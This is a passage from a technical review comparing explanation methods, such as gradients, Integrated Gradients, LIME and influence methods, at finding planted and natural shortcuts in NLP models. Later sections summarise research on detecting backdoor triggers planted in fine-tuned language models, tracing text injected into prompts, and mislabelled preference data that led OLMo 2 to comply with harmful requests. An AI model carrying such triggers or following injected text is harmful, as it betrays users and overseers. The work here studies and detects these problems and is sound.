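| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
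| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LIME, mask token | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.58 / 0.70 |
| LIME, words deleted | 0.94 / 0.63 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.59 / 0.58 |

The gradient norm, one of the methods that need the least compute, found almost every planted token. LIME matched it on single tokens but often missed one of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts.

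Averaging the numbers in each gradient instead of taking the norm cut precision to about 0.4, apparently because the planted token received an extreme score that often had the wrong sign. A norm avoids this problem because it has no sign. For single tokens on IMDB, the averaged gradient ranked the planted token first in 41% of reviews, yet the token's mean rank was 132, so its mean rank in the other 59% must have been about 223. Random scores gave a mean rank of 120, which implies about 240 tokens per review, so the planted token was usually near the bottom when it was not at the top. Gradient times input shows the same pattern.

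### Results for the LSTM

| Method and setting | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
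| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

The methods rank very differently for the LSTM. The gradient norm's precision was close to 0.5 on all six combinations with a two-token shortcut, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. For the ordered pair on IMDB, its mean rank was 50, so the missing token was often far down the list. Its precision was lowest for single tokens on Toxicity, at 0.37, but this was less serious because the mean rank was 2.

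Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, so a developer who tested it only on those would have thought it perfect. It did much worse on some token pairs. For the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for random scores.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm works better for BERT because of residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged and may make the gradients less noisy. They did not test this explanation.

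### How much the settings matter

For Integrated Gradients, the baseline mattered far more than the number of steps. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 barely changed most results, but switching from a zero baseline to a mask baseline raised precision on SST-2's single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.69 to 0.27 on Toxicity.

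With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input for BERT. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size at the start. Shrinking all the embeddings towards zero would then leave the input to the rest of the network unchanged, so every point on the path would rank the tokens the same way. This would also explain why logits and probabilities gave the same precision with this baseline.

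LIME's precision rose with the number of altered copies of the input. For BERT, with words replaced by the unknown-word token, precision on Toxicity's single-token shortcut was 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. How LIME removed words also mattered. On SST-2's token-in-context shortcut, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Only the unknown-word token had appeared in fine-tuning, where it randomly replaced some words.

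### Why another test found so little

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on SST-2 with much worse results. In 30% of the training examples, they added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones. The planted word had the highest gradient score in only 12.1% of cases and the highest Integrated Gradients score in 13.5%.

Bastings and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to averaging the numbers in each token's gradient, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues did to keep the sign. Averaging probably explains much of it, since it lowered precision on SST-2's single tokens from 99% to 41% in the newer test. But 41% is still more than three times the earlier 12.1%, so other differences must matter too. Bastings and colleagues did not test an averaged version of Integrated Gradients.

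One difference is that "dragon" and "lizard" always agreed with the review's true sentiment. BERT could therefore have used the planted word, the rest of the review or both, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not describe checking that it relied on the planted word. In some reviews, a sentiment word may have deserved the top score, so the 12–13% may not reflect the methods' errors alone. Repeating the experiment with the L2 norm would help separate the effect of averaging from that of the data.

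Training-feature attribution, their own method, did much better in the same experiment. The version that trains a small classifier identified the planted word 99.0% of the time when it ranked the training examples by similarity and 67.0% when it ranked them by RIF. Counting the words in RIF's influential examples, without scoring them individually, never put the planted word first.

### What the planted tokens leave open

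Bastings and colleagues used one trained checkpoint and one run per model, so their results do not show how much the rankings vary between training runs. All three tasks were binary classification in English. The shortcuts were all lexical, so the results do not cover word overlap or other abstract patterns. The copied examples made up a sixth of the mixed data, and the rule always held in them, so the signal was much stronger than that of most natural artefacts.

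A saliency method could rank the artificial tokens highly partly because their embeddings are unusual, since the tokens were not in BERT's pretraining data. One could test this by scoring the same tokens in a model trained on them equally often but with random labels. A method that still ranked them first would be responding to something other than the shortcut.

A later experiment found that the gradient norm can help isolate planted examples even when the software isn't told which token to look for. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) represents each text by its words and their saliency scores, then clusters the texts. With the gradient L2 norm, one cluster contained all 227 planted examples and no others. With PMI in place of saliency, the cluster with the highest recall contained 226 of them, but they made up only 22% of its roughly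 1,000 texts.

### Planted cues in generative models

No known study directly repeats the comparison on a generative model, so it is unclear whether the gradient norm would still come first. In the closest test, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used GPT-2 as a sentiment classifier. They planted actors' names in two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews, with one actor appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

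Real names are a more natural cue than "#0", and the model needed very few examples to learn them. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained planted names, GPT-2's accuracy on negative reviews was 70% with the original actor and 33% with an actor tied to positive reviews. When 1% contained them, its accuracy on negative reviews with an actor tied to positive reviews was between 1% and 7%. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

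The researchers compared LIME and Integrated Gradients with their own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, whose output strongly favours one label. The score of token i is:

s_i = Σ_h A_h,i · d_h,i

where A_h,i is the attention that head h gives to the token, and d_h,i is how far the information the head reads from it favours one label over the other. HTA takes a single forward pass.

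Each method scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the actor tied to negative reviews and once with a random name. LIME and HTA separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients, and HTA left the widest gap between their average scores. The random names partly control for any general tendency of a method to favour names. LIME's advantage over Integrated Gradients is consistent with the BERT results on single tokens, but Eshuijs and colleagues did not test the gradient norm. They also ignored the sign of the scores and compared names across reviews instead of ranking the words within each review.

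Later work has usually planted different cues or asked different questions. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights to find text that an attacker has planted in a prompt to make a model give a chosen answer. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, it reached 0.95 precision and recall, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, an earlier tracing method. These scores are for finding whole passages, so they do not show whether attention would find a single planted word.

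*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted the trigger "TY" in 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and changed the sentiment of the responses. It then tested whether different methods could trace the resulting behaviour back to the altered examples. Gradient-based methods consistently did poorly because clean and altered examples were so similar. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, found almost all of the altered examples.

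Known-answer tests that don't plant a shortcut provide weaker evidence. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) built a benchmark of 29,000 examples in which a verb must agree with its subject. As with BLiMP, grammar determines which word should matter, but the model may have relied on a different word.

A test's own settings can also affect how it ranks saliency methods. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked them by how much of a text had to change before the label flipped. For a model fine-tuned on SST-2, seven ways of replacing words gave similar rankings. For an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model, the rankings agreed well only when another model wrote the replacements. Erasing words or using placeholders gave inconsistent rankings, probably because the altered text was too unlike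 the model's training data.

Some researchers look for planted triggers inside the model instead of in the input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a trigger that makes a model respond in French, and scored internal features by multiplying each feature's gradient by its activation. Some late-layer features can score highly because they help produce French words, even though changing them does not control the response to the trigger. The paper therefore combines these scores with experiments that alter the features.

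*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it interacts with the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. The raw scores are misleading because they largely reflect the original model. They correlate at 0.78 between two unrelated fine-tuned models with no trigger. The method recovers the planted trigger only after comparing each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models.

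## Which methods reveal real artefacts in NLP datasets?

Real artefacts are harder to find than planted tokens. They are usually weaker, and nobody has a complete list to check a method against. Researchers can test whether a method finds an artefact that earlier work established, or they can use the method to look for a new one and then edit inputs to see whether the model depends on it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did both on four datasets, comparing saliency, instance attribution, word counts and their own training-feature attribution.

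### Highlighting words in the training data

Training-feature attribution finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and scores the words in them. For the film review "great movie, 6/10.", it might return the training review "like it. Rating 8/10." with "8/10" highlighted.

The gradient version measures how a training example's influence would change if one of its words changed slightly. Let I(z, x) be the influence of training example z on the prediction for x, according to any instance attribution method. The score of word j in z comes from ∇_j I(z, x), the gradient with respect to that word's embedding. With nearest neighbours, for instance, the influence is −‖f_z − f_x‖², where f_z and f_x are the model's internal representations of z and x. A word scores highly if a small change to its embedding would greatly change the distance between the two representations.

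For each prediction on a validation set, the software finds the most influential training examples and scores their words. The analyst then pools the scores, as with ordinary saliency, or reads the heat maps if the artefact is abstract. Finally, the analyst edits the suspected feature in real inputs and checks whether the predictions change.

### Ratings in film reviews

The first test used the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews, which BERT was already known to depend on. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 reviews and chose 100 test reviews that contain a rating. A method succeeds on a review if the five words it ranks highest include a number from 1 to 10.

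| Method | Rating in the top five (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 |
| Gradient | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 78 |
| Relative influence (RIF) alone | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours + gradient | 84 |
| Nearest neighbours + Integrated Gradients | 53 |
| Nearest neighbours + word classifier | 99 |
| RIF + gradient | 98 |
| RIF + Integrated Gradients | 78 |
| RIF + word classifier | 48 |

The last six rows are versions of training-feature attribution. Three of them beat Integrated Gradients, one ties and two do worse. The word classifier, which learns to tell the most influential training examples from the least influential, produces both the best and the worst of the six results, depending on how the examples are ranked. Someone who didn't already know about the ratings could not have known to choose the version that scores 99%.

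The comparison also favours the combined methods because their five words come from a list pooled over the top and bottom 10% of the training examples (500 reviews at each end), while a saliency method's five words come from one review. Pooling moves recurring words up the list. Integrated Gradients put a rating in the top five for 78 of the 100 reviews, so pooling its scores would probably have brought ratings to the top as well.

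The percentages for word counts, 20% for PMI and 0% for the z test of Gardner and colleagues, measure something different from those for the other methods, because each statistic produces one list for the whole training set. The 20% means that one of PMI's top five words was a number. The z test had no numbers in its top five but some in its top ten. An analyst who read the top ten words from either list would therefore have come across the artefact without using the model, but the counts could not have shown whether BERT had learned it.

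A high rank also does not mean that the rating decided the prediction. RIF with gradients listed a rating for 98% of the reviews, but inverting the rating changed the predicted label in only 34%.

### Word overlap between two sentences

Saliency has a more basic problem with word overlap. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a heat map of the hypothesis can highlight only shared words, whether the model responds to the repetition or to the words themselves. Ordinary MNLI training pairs also contain words that appear in only one sentence. If a method highlights mostly shared words in those pairs, that is at least some evidence that repetition matters.

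Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined HANS pairs that it wrongly labelled as entailment. They measured how often the top-scoring word in an influential training pair occurred in both of its sentences:

| Method | Top word in both sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 16.7 |
| RIF alone | 32.0 |
| RIF + gradient | 37.9 |
| RIF + Integrated Gradients | 39.5 |
| Nearest neighbours + gradient | 71.6 |
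| Nearest neighbours + Integrated Gradients | 80.9 |

Adding word scores to the influential examples found by RIF improved the result by only six to eight percentage points. Nearest neighbours with word scores did much better, but the table has no figure for nearest neighbours alone, so we can't tell how much the word scores contributed.

An earlier comparison of instance attribution methods by Pezeshkpour and colleagues gives some indication. For each method, they measured the average word overlap between the two sentences of the training pairs it retrieved, again for HANS pairs wrongly labelled as entailment.

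| Method | Overlap, top example | Overlap, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nearest neighbours, distance, model not trained on NLI | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Nearest neighbours, distance | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours, dot product | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Influence function | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Representer points | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| RIF | 0.55 | 0.56 |
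| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |

RIF and nearest neighbours retrieved pairs with almost the same overlap. If this was also true in the later experiment, the large gap between the two methods there must have come mainly from the words each combination highlighted.

The paper concludes that similarity methods tend to find more overlap than gradient methods, but the table divides differently. The four methods at 0.55 or above limit the effect of large vectors, and those at 0.43 or 0.44 mostly do not. Distance does this because

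−‖f_t − f_i‖² = 2 f_t · f_i − ‖f_i‖² − ‖f_t‖²

which subtracts the squared length of the training example's representation from the dot product. The pattern fits the earlier finding that a few examples with very large gradients dominate the plain influence rankings, whatever the test input.

In the second row of the table, representations from a general-purpose sentence model retrieved no more overlap than random choice, so the effect depends on what BERT learned from the NLI data. But BERT may have grouped the pairs by label rather than by overlap. The neighbours of a pair that it labels as entailment are probably entailed pairs themselves, and overlap is more common among those. Random pairs labelled "entailment" would have been a better baseline than random pairs with any label.

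### An influence-based measure of an artefact

Han and colleagues used all the training examples to measure how strongly an artefact is associated with influence. For a HANS pair about a manager and a secretary, the training pairs that most supported BERT's prediction were unrelated to managers, such as "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". However, the two sentences in a pair tended to share many words, in both the most supporting and the most opposing pairs.

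To capture this pattern, they fit a curve for each test pair:

overlap ≈ a + b·s + c·s²

Here s is a training example's influence, in standard deviations from the mean. The coefficient c is positive if overlap is high at both ends of the ranking and close to zero if overlap is unrelated to influence. If we ignore the linear term, c = 0.0033 means that an example ten standard deviations from the mean has an overlap 0.33 higher than an example of average influence. The table gives the average coefficients, multiplied by 1,000.

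| Test pairs | c for overlap | c for negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 | |
| HANS, predicted non-entailment | 3.30 | |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 | |
| HANS, entailed pairs | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with the hypothesis negated | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues infer that BERT relies less on overlap in ordinary text than in HANS. They may be right, but HANS pairs overlap completely, unlike ordinary pairs, so the coefficient could partly reflect how closely the test pairs resemble training pairs. The negation experiment is better evidence that the measure responds to the input. Adding "not" to a hypothesis made negation more common among the influential examples and sharply reduced the role of overlap.

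The coefficient also cannot identify what decided a prediction. In the first two rows, it was almost the same whether BERT followed the overlap rule or went against it. The researchers interpret this as BERT recognizing the overlap in both cases. They describe finding an artefact in the most influential examples as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

Even "necessary" may be too strong. In the comparison of retrieved examples, the influence function's top examples had an overlap of 0.43, barely above the 0.40 for random examples, although the test pairs were chosen because BERT had misclassified them as entailment. Differences in setup could explain this. Han and colleagues computed influence over BERT's last four layers and fit the curve to all 10,000 training examples, while the comparison used only the final layer and looked at no more than ten examples.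 An analyst who reads only a short list could therefore miss an artefact that is visible in the full ranking.

### New artefacts in tweets and questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for artefacts that nobody had reported. One search used 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had found that toxicity detectors tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American Vernacular English. Reading the influential training tweets revealed no clear anomaly. Pooling word scores over misclassified tweets was more productive, once the researchers had excluded words on a list of hate-speech terms. They then masked each suspicious token in the tweets that contained it.

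| Masked token | Listed by | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "white" | Training-feature attribution | 33.3 |
| "you" | Both | 13.6 |
| "the" | Saliency | 12.7 |
| "is" | Training-feature attribution | 12.5 |
| Full stop | Saliency | 12.1 |
| Colon | Saliency | 11.1 |
| "@" | Both | 10.5 |
| Exclamation mark | Training-feature attribution | 7.6 |
| "&" | Saliency | 7.1 |
| "trash" | Training-feature attribution | 5.0 |
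| Random token | | 1.8 |

Every listed token had a larger effect than a random one. The average effect was 11.2% for the six tokens that saliency listed and 13.8% for the six that training-feature attribution listed, but the attribution average falls to 9.8% without "white". PMI and the z test also ranked "is", the full stop and "trash" highly, which means that much of this could be found from the data alone.

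The flip rates show that the model depends on these tokens, but not that all of them are artefacts. "White trash" is an insult, and people often address insults to "you" or to another user's "@" name. A full stop is harder to defend as a reason for changing a prediction. Part of that effect could come from masking several full stops in the same tweet, which would change more of the text than masking one random token. The experiment also does not show whether any of these tokens causes the higher scores for African-American Vernacular English.

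The second search used BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, and instance attribution provided the clue. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?", which has the same form but an unrelated subject. For half of the test questions containing "same", that word was among the ten strongest signs that a training example was influential.

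To test whether the form mattered, they rewrote every test question of this type in two ways. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X and Y the same?" should not affect the answer, but it changed 10% of the predictions. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse the answer, but only 23% of the predictions reversed.

The model is clearly bad at these questions, but the second result could have an explanation other than a shortcut based on form. A model that ignored "same" and "different" and only checked whether the paragraph discussed both things would also keep most of its answers. The 10% is more direct evidence that wording matters, though "Is X and Y the same?" is slightly ungrammatical. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that this form of question is not tied to one answer across the dataset, so it doesn't quite meet their definition of an artefact.

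### Did the tests favour the explanation methods?

By the researchers' own count, saliency exposed the artefacts in IMDB and the tweets, instance attribution exposed those in HANS and BoolQ, and training-feature attribution exposed all four. The results differ by type of artefact because ratings and punctuation marks are single tokens, while word overlap and sentence form are not. Training-feature attribution combines both kinds of method, so it is less surprising that it exposes both types.

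The more serious problem is that the examples already contained the known artefacts. Every IMDB test review had a rating, and McCoy and colleagues had built HANS to expose the overlap rule. These tests therefore measure whether a method points to the artefact once someone has assembled suitable examples, rather than how likely a developer is to find it in an ordinary sample. PMI and the z test used only the training data, without these examples, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution against a direct comparison.

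The IMDB test also counts only successes. If a rating is one of five highlighted words, the other four might be words of praise, actors' names or noise, and an analyst who isn't looking for ratings has to decide which to investigate. A fairer test would give the analyst an ordinary sample and count both the artefacts found and the suspicions that turned out to be false.

The searches in tweets and BoolQ come closer to this, because the artefacts were not known in advance. But the researchers knew from earlier work that hate-speech detectors were biased, and they concentrated on misclassified examples. Concentrating on errors is sensible for debugging but, like subset discovery, it can miss shortcuts that lead to correct answers.

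### Later searches without a list of suspects

More recent methods try to find artefacts without assembling examples around a suspected one. In Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK pipeline, a language model reads a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline keeps only patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then edits these patterns out of examples and tests the trained classifier on the edited text.

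On MNLI, the pipeline found negation and three versions of word overlap without being given a list of known artefacts. But language models have probably read papers about MNLI's artefacts, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than it appears.

The pipeline also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of them mention demographic groups, covering six of the eight that the dataset's annotators had marked. PMI's ten highest-ranked words were all insults and covered none of the groups. BERT and RoBERTa both depended on all ten patterns when the edits removed patterns together, but BERT depended on nine when the edits removed one at a time.

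Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's last layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups, which combine the two labels with the eight demographic groups, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 64.8% when they used the PMI words instead. With a different training method, the PMI words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%, so a more interpretable list of artefacts doesn't guarantee a larger improvement.

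### Data for reward models and chatbots

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. They may first train a reward model to predict the preferred response, then use it to guide the chatbot's training. If the preferred responses share a superficial feature, the reward model or the chatbot could learn that feature instead of quality.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In the part that tests whether a response stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. Markdown headers were a cue in the part about factual accuracy. In the part about safety, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. But refusing is often the right response to an unsafe request, so this correlation may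 reflect the task. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical test.

These are correlations in a benchmark, and the study did not test whether any reward model uses them. A cue in the data does not always harm a model trained on it. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious cues of different strengths in synthetic tasks and trained language models with three common methods. Stronger cues often made the models worse, and no training method was best throughout.

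Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a problem that nobody had planted and confirmed its source by retraining. They studied OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. In the last stage they examined, the developers trained the model on 378,341 response pairs using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes the accepted response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

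Let a(p, r) be the average internal activation of the model before this stage, over the tokens of response r to prompt p. Each training pair and each change in behaviour gets a vector:

v_pair = a(p, accepted) − a(p, rejected)

v_change = a(p, response after DPO) − a(p, response before DPO)

A high cosine between the two vectors suggests that the training pair pushed the model towards the change. Xiao and Aranguri computed these similarities for a random sample of users' prompts and training pairs, then clustered the results. One cluster contained responses with section titles in bold, and another contained longer replies to short greetings. In a third, the model had begun to comply with some harmful requests when they came with harmless extra instructions. The associated training pairs were mislabelled, with the harmful response marked as accepted and the refusal as rejected. An automated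 process had selected the accepted responses using scores from another language model.

Once they knew what to look for, they built an average change vector from 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and used it to rank all training pairs. They compared this ranking with one based on gradients and one from a language model that judged how harmful each response was. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 120 test prompts after retraining with the top-ranked pairs removed or their labels switched. The original rate was 7.63%.

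| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Language model as judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

The activation ranking gave the lowest rate when changing 30,000 pairs, but the judge and the gradients both did better than it when removing only 3,000. Switching labels at random also reduced the rate to 4.96%, so not all of the fall to 1.66% is due to finding the right pairs. Results after random removal ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests that differences of about a percentage point between methods may not be meaningful. Ranking the full dataset would cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

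Removing pairs barely changed the model's scores in mathematics and instruction following. Switching 30,000 labels lowered its mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68% under every ranking tested.

This search did not start from a suspected flaw, but it could only find behaviours that the sampled prompts triggered. Xiao and Aranguri also had to read the clusters to work out what the members of each had in common and which clusters mattered. They tested one behaviour in one family of models, because the developers of other competitive open models had not released the data and intermediate versions needed for retraining.

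## Can people find an artefact they do not already suspect?

An explanation can show an artefact, but someone still has to notice it and recognise it as a problem. Xiao and Aranguri did this without suspecting a particular artefact beforehand, but they were experts using their own method. Controlled studies give a better idea of how well other people would do.

Confirming a suspected shortcut is much easier than discovering an unknown one, because the developer already knows which texts to collect and what to edit in them. In intermediate cases, the developer knows that the model relies on some word but not which one.

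### Planted artefacts in images

The most direct test of this difference used images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted an artefact in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

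To check that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network did not already assign to that class, j:

spurious score = P(prediction is j after adding the artefact | prediction was not j before)

They counted a network as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 and as a normal model if it scored below 0.1 on all three artefacts.

For heat maps, they then made three comparisons using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images:

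- **Known artefact:** the shortcut model's heat map for an image with the artefact is compared with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the two models' heat maps are compared on images without the artefact. A high score means that a developer who has only such images is unlikely to notice a problem.
- **False alarm:** the two models' heat maps are compared on images with the artefact. A high score means that the normal model also appears to rely on it.

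The table shows the bone age results, first for the tag and then for the blur. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Method | Known artefact | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
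| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well but not the blur. They also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it.

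Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps do not reveal an unknown artefact, but the scores alone don't establish this. By their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so the two models' heat maps did differ for three of the methods. But the heat maps of two normal models from separate training runs might differ just as much, and a developer with only one model would have nothing to compare it with.

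The study also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures a model's reliance on a concept that the user defines with examples, such as images with tags. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from others, then measures how moving in that direction affects the score for a class. When given each artefact as a concept, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Its scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign that anything was wrong. The researchers also tried generating candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

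Influence functions had a similar limitation. If a test image contained the artefact and the model relied on it, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But the developer had to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. Shortcut models even scored better on a common quality check, the share of top-ranked training images with the same label as the test image.

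### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible artefacts and did not warn the other. The table gives the median answers.

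| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led participants to reject the shortcut model. With one, only TCAV did, and only for visible artefacts.

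The explanations may still have affected people who received no warning. Their median rating for the shortcut model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated the normal model higher than the shortcut model, so these two methods did not simply make them more sceptical of both models. Influence functions might have done so, because the normal model's median fell to 3 as well. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a deployment, and it does not show that anyone identified the artefact.

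### What carries over to text

The SSIM scores are not evidence about text, and Adebayo and colleagues limit their conclusions to image models. But the methods failed for reasons that also apply to text. A heat map can highlight only what is in the input, and TCAV, like a challenge set for text, can test only what its user has thought of.

Some text artefacts should be easier to find than a hospital tag, because software can pool a word's scores over many documents more easily than a pixel's scores over many images. This advantage does not apply to abstract artefacts such as word overlap or writing style, which resemble the blur.

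False alarms can also occur in text. An analyst who already suspects a token might take a high score as confirmation, but editing the token would expose the error.

### Information that a classifier can use

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to these results from the same year, tests whether explanations contain any information about an unknown artefact, regardless of whether people can see it. For each artefact, the paper trains 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models. It uses explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a second network to tell the two kinds apart, then tests that network on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The EDS is the second network's accuracy, where 50% is chance.

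The idea comes from information theory. If the second network were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be:

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of shortcut models and those of normal models. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the network was often not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

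The table shows results on two datasets of simple shapes, with either a small square or random noise as the artefact. The first number in each cell is the percentage accuracy on all images, and the second is the percentage accuracy on only the images that lack the artefact and belong to classes it was never tied to.

| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, noise |
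|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 79.9 / 59.0 | 71.7 / 61.0 | 100 / 100 | 98.7 / 98.4 |
| TracIn | 88.7 / 86.0 | 79.5 / 70.7 | 67.5 / 61.5 | 70.3 / 64.5 |
| Concept extraction | 71.5 / 57.8 | 74.4 / 65.2 | 59.5 / 56.2 | 56.9 / 56.6 |

Every score is above 50%, even for images unrelated to the artefact. On 3dshapes, heat maps of such images were enough to identify the shortcut models almost perfectly, although the researchers could see nothing in the maps that would help a person do so.

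Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier SSIM-based scores are hard to interpret. In a simulation, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-artefact measure, close to the 1.000 for ideal heat maps. EDS separated the two clearly, at 51% for noise and 82% for ideal heat maps.

However, an explanation may contain information that a person cannot use. Suppose that shortcut models produce heat maps that are 2% brighter on average. A network trained on thousands of labelled heat maps could learn this, but a developer looking at one model would not know how bright its heat maps ought to be. Even a developer who noticed the difference would not know what the shortcut was.

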